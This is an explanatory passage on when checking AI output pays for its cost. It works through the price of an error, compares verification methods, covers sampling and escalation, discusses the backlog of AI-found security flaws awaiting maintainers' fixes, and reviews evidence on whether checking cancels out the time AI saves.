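When a person reviews code after the agent, the human review adds value only by catching bugs the agent missed. If each bug costs $1,000, the human review prevents only about $20 of further losses and costs $50. A team might still buy both reviews if it evaluates them together, because the pair costs $70 and is worth buying once a bug costs more than about $430.

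The ten-point gain from human review is the least reliable figure here, because half the benchmark's bugs came from reviews in which people had caught them. Agents also did worse on one company's private code, where human review might add more. If it added 20 points, it would be worth its cost when a bug costs more than $1,250. But people did relatively better on maintainability problems than on severe bugs, so the extra bugs they catch may cost less than average.

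Monperrus argues that human review already costs more than it is worth, but gives no price for a missed bug. With these figures, review isn't worth its cost for an ordinary bug that would cost a few hundred dollars, but it is for one that would cost $10,000.

The calculation also leaves out the other benefits of review, such as shared knowledge and a named person who answers for each change, and the cost of waiting for the reviewer, which is not part of the $50. A team with $1,000 bugs should keep human review if it thinks these benefits, minus the cost of waiting, are worth more than about $30 per change.

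### Putting a price on an error

*L* is usually the hardest number to estimate. Zellinger (2026), in *White Elephants and Cash Cows*, a thesis on the economics of AI models, calls it the "price of error" and defines it as the amount a user would pay to avoid one mistake. Zellinger estimates it for a medical diagnosis from malpractice lawsuits, using four rounded figures. A lawsuit costs $500,000, two-thirds of lawsuits involve a genuine error, a doctor faces one lawsuit per 100,000 diagnoses, and one diagnosis in 100 is wrong. The chance that a wrong diagnosis leads to a lawsuit is then (2/3 × 1/100,000) / (1/100), or one in 1,500, so

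price of error = $500,000 / 1,500 ≈ $333

The thesis also gives the figure as about $1,000, so it is only a rough guide. More seriously, the figure measures what an error costs the doctor or the insurer, so a patient who is harmed and never sues counts as zero. A hospital that used $333 as its *L* would skip checks its patients would gladly pay for.

A better model is worth considering before paying for a check, because it may lower the error rate for less money. Zellinger found that on difficult maths questions, reasoning models, which work at length before answering, were the better buy once an error cost more than about $0.20, assuming waiting time cost nothing. The tests used models from 2025, but the comparison probably still holds for most work, since a stronger model adds cents per question while a person's time costs dollars per minute.

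### The checks side by side

The figures below come from the experiments described in earlier sections. Those experiments used different tasks and models, so a higher detection rate doesn't show that one check is better than another.

| Check | Effort | Detection | False alarms | Blind spot | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up claims | 3 to 25 minutes per claim by hand | 34% to 64% for automatic programs | 12% to 59% on research reports | Omissions | Claims that a decision depends on |
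| Checking that references exist and match | Seconds by program, 1 to 3 minutes by hand | 22% to 99% | 4% to 48% | Real sources that don't support the claim | Every reference |
| Reading the cited source | 3 to 25 minutes per claim | Rarely measured | Rarely measured | Sources that are wrong or out of date | Central claims |
| Supplying documents | Hours to set up, cents per question | Prevents errors instead of catching them | None | Documents the search missed | Many questions about the same material |
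| Running tests | Minutes to write, seconds to run | 17% for general tests, 69% for tests aimed at a known bug | Depends on the expected results | Inputs nobody considered | All code |
| Formal proof | Hours to months, less with AI | Every breach of the stated rule | Correct code may lack a proof | A rule that is wrong or incomplete | Small, critical parts |
| Asking again | About ten times the cost of one answer | Good on guesses, near chance on repeated errors | Depends on the threshold | False beliefs the model repeats | Short answers with no source to consult |
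| Asking a model for a verdict | Less than one answer | 79% to 98% on small problems | 26% to 57% | Beliefs the models share | Deciding what to check first |
| Review agent | $0.13 to $3, plus reading time | 44% to 72% | Not measured | Unwritten requirements | Every code change |
| Expert reading of text | 4 to 14 minutes per legal file | 75% for law students with a checklist | About two per defect found | Plausible errors, especially after seeing the model's view | Text that could do serious harm |
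| Human code review | 1.4 to 8 hours per 1,000 lines | About half of faults | Rarely measured | Security flaws, unless told to look | Consequential changes |

### Four decisions

For a casual factual question, a 5% base rate of errors is reasonable. If looking up the answer takes three minutes of time worth $20 an hour and catches 90% of errors, the lookup costs $1 and is worth doing when a wrong answer would cost more than about $22. That justifies checking the time of the last train home, but not a fact in an argument about a film. If the chatbot links to its source and opening the link takes 30 seconds, the threshold drops below $4.

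A literature review needs at least two checks, because invented references and unsupported claims are different errors. The estimates below for checking references assume that 2% of them are wrong, that the researcher's time is worth $40 an hour, and that checking a reference by hand takes two minutes. Running bibtex-updater and checking the references it flags is worthwhile if a bad reference costs more than about $5. GPT-5.1 with database lookups detects more errors, but 96% of its flags would be false, so its threshold is about $34. Checking every reference by hand is worthwhile if a bad reference costs more than $67.

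Reading the sources can be better value than that last check. If 10% of the claims lack support, and five minutes with the source catches 80% of those, reading is worthwhile when catching an unsupported claim is worth more than about $42. Each reading takes longer than checking a reference, but is four times as likely to find an error. A bad reference can get a paper rejected, so a researcher will normally want to run the program on the whole list, then read the sources for the claims that the review's conclusions depend on.

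With a throwaway script, the user can lower *L* instead of raising *d*. Suppose a model writes a script to rename 200 holiday photos. Copying the folder and running the script on the copy takes two minutes. If the names come out wrong, the user deletes the copy and tries again, losing a few minutes. Reading the code carefully would take longer. But if the script runs on the only copies of the photos and might delete some, the possible loss is much greater, and the user should either read the code or make a backup first.

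At the other extreme, suppose a bug in a change to payment software would charge 10,000 customers twice and cost $5 per customer to put right, or $50,000 in total. Human review after the agent's review costs $50 and would prevent about $1,000 of losses on average. Under the earlier assumptions, 3.6% of changes would still contain a bug after both reviews. A specialist who charges $500 and catches a quarter of those bugs would be worth hiring only if a bug cost more than about $56,000. The company could also release the change to 100 customers first, which would limit the damage to $500 if somebody notices the double charge before the full release.

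The rule is harder to apply to medical software because money can't restore a patient's health. It works with averages, so it treats a small chance of a death like a small regular expense, and few hospitals or regulators would accept that. The law may also require particular checks even when the rule wouldn't justify them. The rule can still help a hospital choose where to spend the next hour of checking.

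### Sampling and escalation

If a check pays for one answer, it pays for every similar answer, so the main value of checking only a sample is to measure the base rate, which shows whether the full check is worthwhile. Solving the rule for *b*, the check pays when

*b* > (*c* + *rf*) / [*d*(*L* − *r*) + *rf*]

Suppose an automatic check on a shop's chatbot costs $0.10 per answer, catches 80% of errors and flags 10% of correct answers. If each flag costs $5 to follow up and each uncaught error costs $50, the check saves money when more than about 1.6% of answers are wrong.

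If a random sample of *n* answers contains no errors, the shop can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. It would need more than 180 clean answers to conclude that the rate is under 1.6%. Both figures assume that the people reading the sample catch every error in it.

Microsoft makes a similar distinction when documenting old software. An expert who confirms the rules in one module has shown only that this module is right. Checking a representative sample of all the rules takes more effort, but it also gives an estimate of how often the rest need correcting.

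Escalation means running an inexpensive check on everything and an expensive one only on items that look doubtful. It works because errors are more common among the items that get the second check. In the opening example, 5% of claims were wrong, and the first check caught 80% of the errors and flagged 10% of the correct claims. The error rate was therefore much higher among flagged claims than among the rest. Suppose an expert charges $50 per claim and catches 80% of the errors in either group.

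| Claims sent to the expert | Share wrong | Pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| All claims, with no earlier check | 5% | $1,250 |
| Flagged claims | 30% | $210 |
| Passed claims | 1.2% | $5,400 |

The last figure is optimistic. Errors that got past the first check may also be harder for the expert to see.

Zellinger tested a form of escalation on difficult maths questions. When Alibaba's Qwen3 model wrote an unusually long chain of reasoning, the system passed the question to a person. Passing 7.5% of questions to a person cut the error rate from 3% to under 1%. The model alone would have got about 30 of every 1,000 questions wrong, so the 75 that went to a person must have included at least 20 of those.

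Escalation depends on a good sign that an answer may be wrong. The length of OpenAI o3's reasoning did not help find its errors. Zellinger also tried passing questions from a weaker model to a stronger one when the weaker model had low confidence in its answer. If waiting time cost nothing, using the stronger model for every question was usually better once an error cost more than $0.10. The exception was a system that started with Llama 3.1 405B, which got more questions wrong than the other two starting models but was better at detecting its own mistakes.

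### When follow-up is the limit

The rule assumes that somebody follows up every flag. If a team has time for 20 flags a week and its tools raise 100, a tool that finds more errors only lengthens the queue. Following up a flag is then worthwhile only if it is more valuable than whatever else the team could do in that time.

Security research shows this on a large scale. Anthropic (2026) uses its Claude models to look for security flaws in open-source software and publishes a running count. These were the totals on 2 November 2026:

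| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Anthropic calls human review of the findings "the rate limiting step", but maintainers are also struggling to keep up with the reports they receive. Openwall (2026) quotes the same page from May, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had fixed 97. The share fixed has since doubled to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known fix has tripled to about 4,460. The true growth may be larger, since Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the November totals leave out many duplicates it had previously counted.

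The firms confirmed 94.2% of what they reviewed, a very high precision, but a confirmed flaw can still be a duplicate or one that the maintainer has good reason not to fix. In the rule's terms, a correct flag takes *r* to follow up even when its *L* is close to zero.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, argues that the Glasswing project gives maintainers too much work for too little benefit. VulnCheck counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. It also reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service. They decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and rated the other six as low severity.

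Anthropic's total of 629 fixes suggests that VulnCheck's count is too low. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) also finds that part of the criticism rests on a misreading of the figures, and that the figures exclude flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own software. Even so, the queue of open-source reports is growing.

One remedy is to filter the results more strictly before anyone outside sees them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. This saves the maintainers work, but someone still has to do the filtering, which may discard some real flaws.

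### Doing the task yourself

Sometimes checking the model's work takes longer than doing the work. The programmer Glyph (2025), in *The Futzing Fraction*, offers a formula for spotting this:

FF = (*W* + *I* + *C* + *E*) / (*P* × *H*)

*W* is the time to write a prompt, *I* the time the model takes, *C* the time to check the result, and *E* the model's price converted into working time. *P* is the chance that the result is good enough to use, and *H* is the time a person would need without AI. If the fraction is above 1, using the model wastes time.

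In Glyph's example, a task takes a person 45 minutes. Each attempt with the model takes five minutes to write the prompt, one to run, and five to check, and the price is negligible. If the model needs two attempts on average, *P* is 1/2 and the fraction is 0.49, so using the model takes about half the time. The fraction rises to 0.73 with three attempts, 0.98 with four, and 1.22 with five. If each check takes 17 minutes instead of five, the model saves no time even with two attempts.

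Dividing by *P* assumes that a user can keep trying until the model succeeds. Zellinger criticises a similar measure, arguing that asking the same question repeatedly doesn't reliably produce a right answer. The formula still works if the user tries only once. If *A* stands for *W* + *I* + *C* + *E*, one attempt followed by doing the task by hand if it fails takes *A* + (1 − *P*)*H* on average. That is less than *H* whenever *A* is less than *PH*, which is the same as the fraction being below 1. Before a second attempt, the user should re-estimate *P*, which will often be lower now that the model has failed once.

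Glyph expects people to underestimate *C* and overestimate *P*. People remember a prompt that saves four hours but dismiss each failed ten-minute attempt as trivial, so they may spend six hours on a four-hour task without noticing. Setting a time limit before starting helps prevent this.

The formula has no term for errors that get past the check, so it overstates the model's benefit for a person who barely checks. It also leaves out mistakes in work done by hand. Still, if a proper check would take longer than the task itself, the model can't save time, however accurate it is.

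### Does checking cancel the time saved?

Much of the disagreement about AI and productivity comes from measuring different things. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) contrasts a stopwatch view, which counts the time one person spends, with a ledger view, which compares two whole ways of working up to the point where somebody uses the result. An analyst who skips checking saves the most time on the stopwatch view, but the ledger view may show that the work has only moved to whoever finds the mistake.

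The best-known evidence that AI doesn't save time comes from a METR trial in which experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. The data date from February to June 2025 (METR, 2026). The trial timed whole tasks, including prompting and checking, so it doesn't show how much of the delay checking caused.

METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025 but later warned that the results were unreliable. Many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small. According to Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026), METR now thinks developers are probably gaining more time than in early 2025, but has only very weak evidence of how much. The earlier finding of a 20% slowdown, though fair for its time, is therefore a poor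 guide to current tools.

Other trials found clear gains. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which developers with GitHub Copilot finished a programming task 55.8% faster, and three field experiments at large firms in which developers with an AI assistant completed more tasks. Task counts can overstate the gain because they leave out the time colleagues spend on reviews and repairs. Yang and colleagues cite a study of 4,335 pull requests at a company that adopted automatic review. Developers acted on many of the comments, but pull requests took longer on average to close.

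The 2026 experiment with law students comes closer to Lijo's ledger, because the 26% time saving accounts for time spent checking the assistant's answers, and the students also caught more defects. The saving is likely to be smaller when users have no linked quotations and have to search for the evidence.

Saving time may also not increase output. In a survey reported in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), users of generative AI reported substantial time savings, but the correlation between their own estimates of time saved and change in output was only 0.008. Checking is one possible reason, but people may also have produced the same amount in less time and kept the time they saved.

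A team can measure the trade-off in its own work with what Lijo calls the breakeven defect cost, the cost per undetected error above which the tool loses money. Suppose AI saves $50 of working time per report, after subtracting checking time, but two more reports in every 100 go out with a serious error. The tool then saves money only if such an error costs less than $50 / 0.02, or $2,500. The team should count time spent redoing bad drafts only once. Lijo's earlier measure added the cost of a full redo to completion times that already included it.
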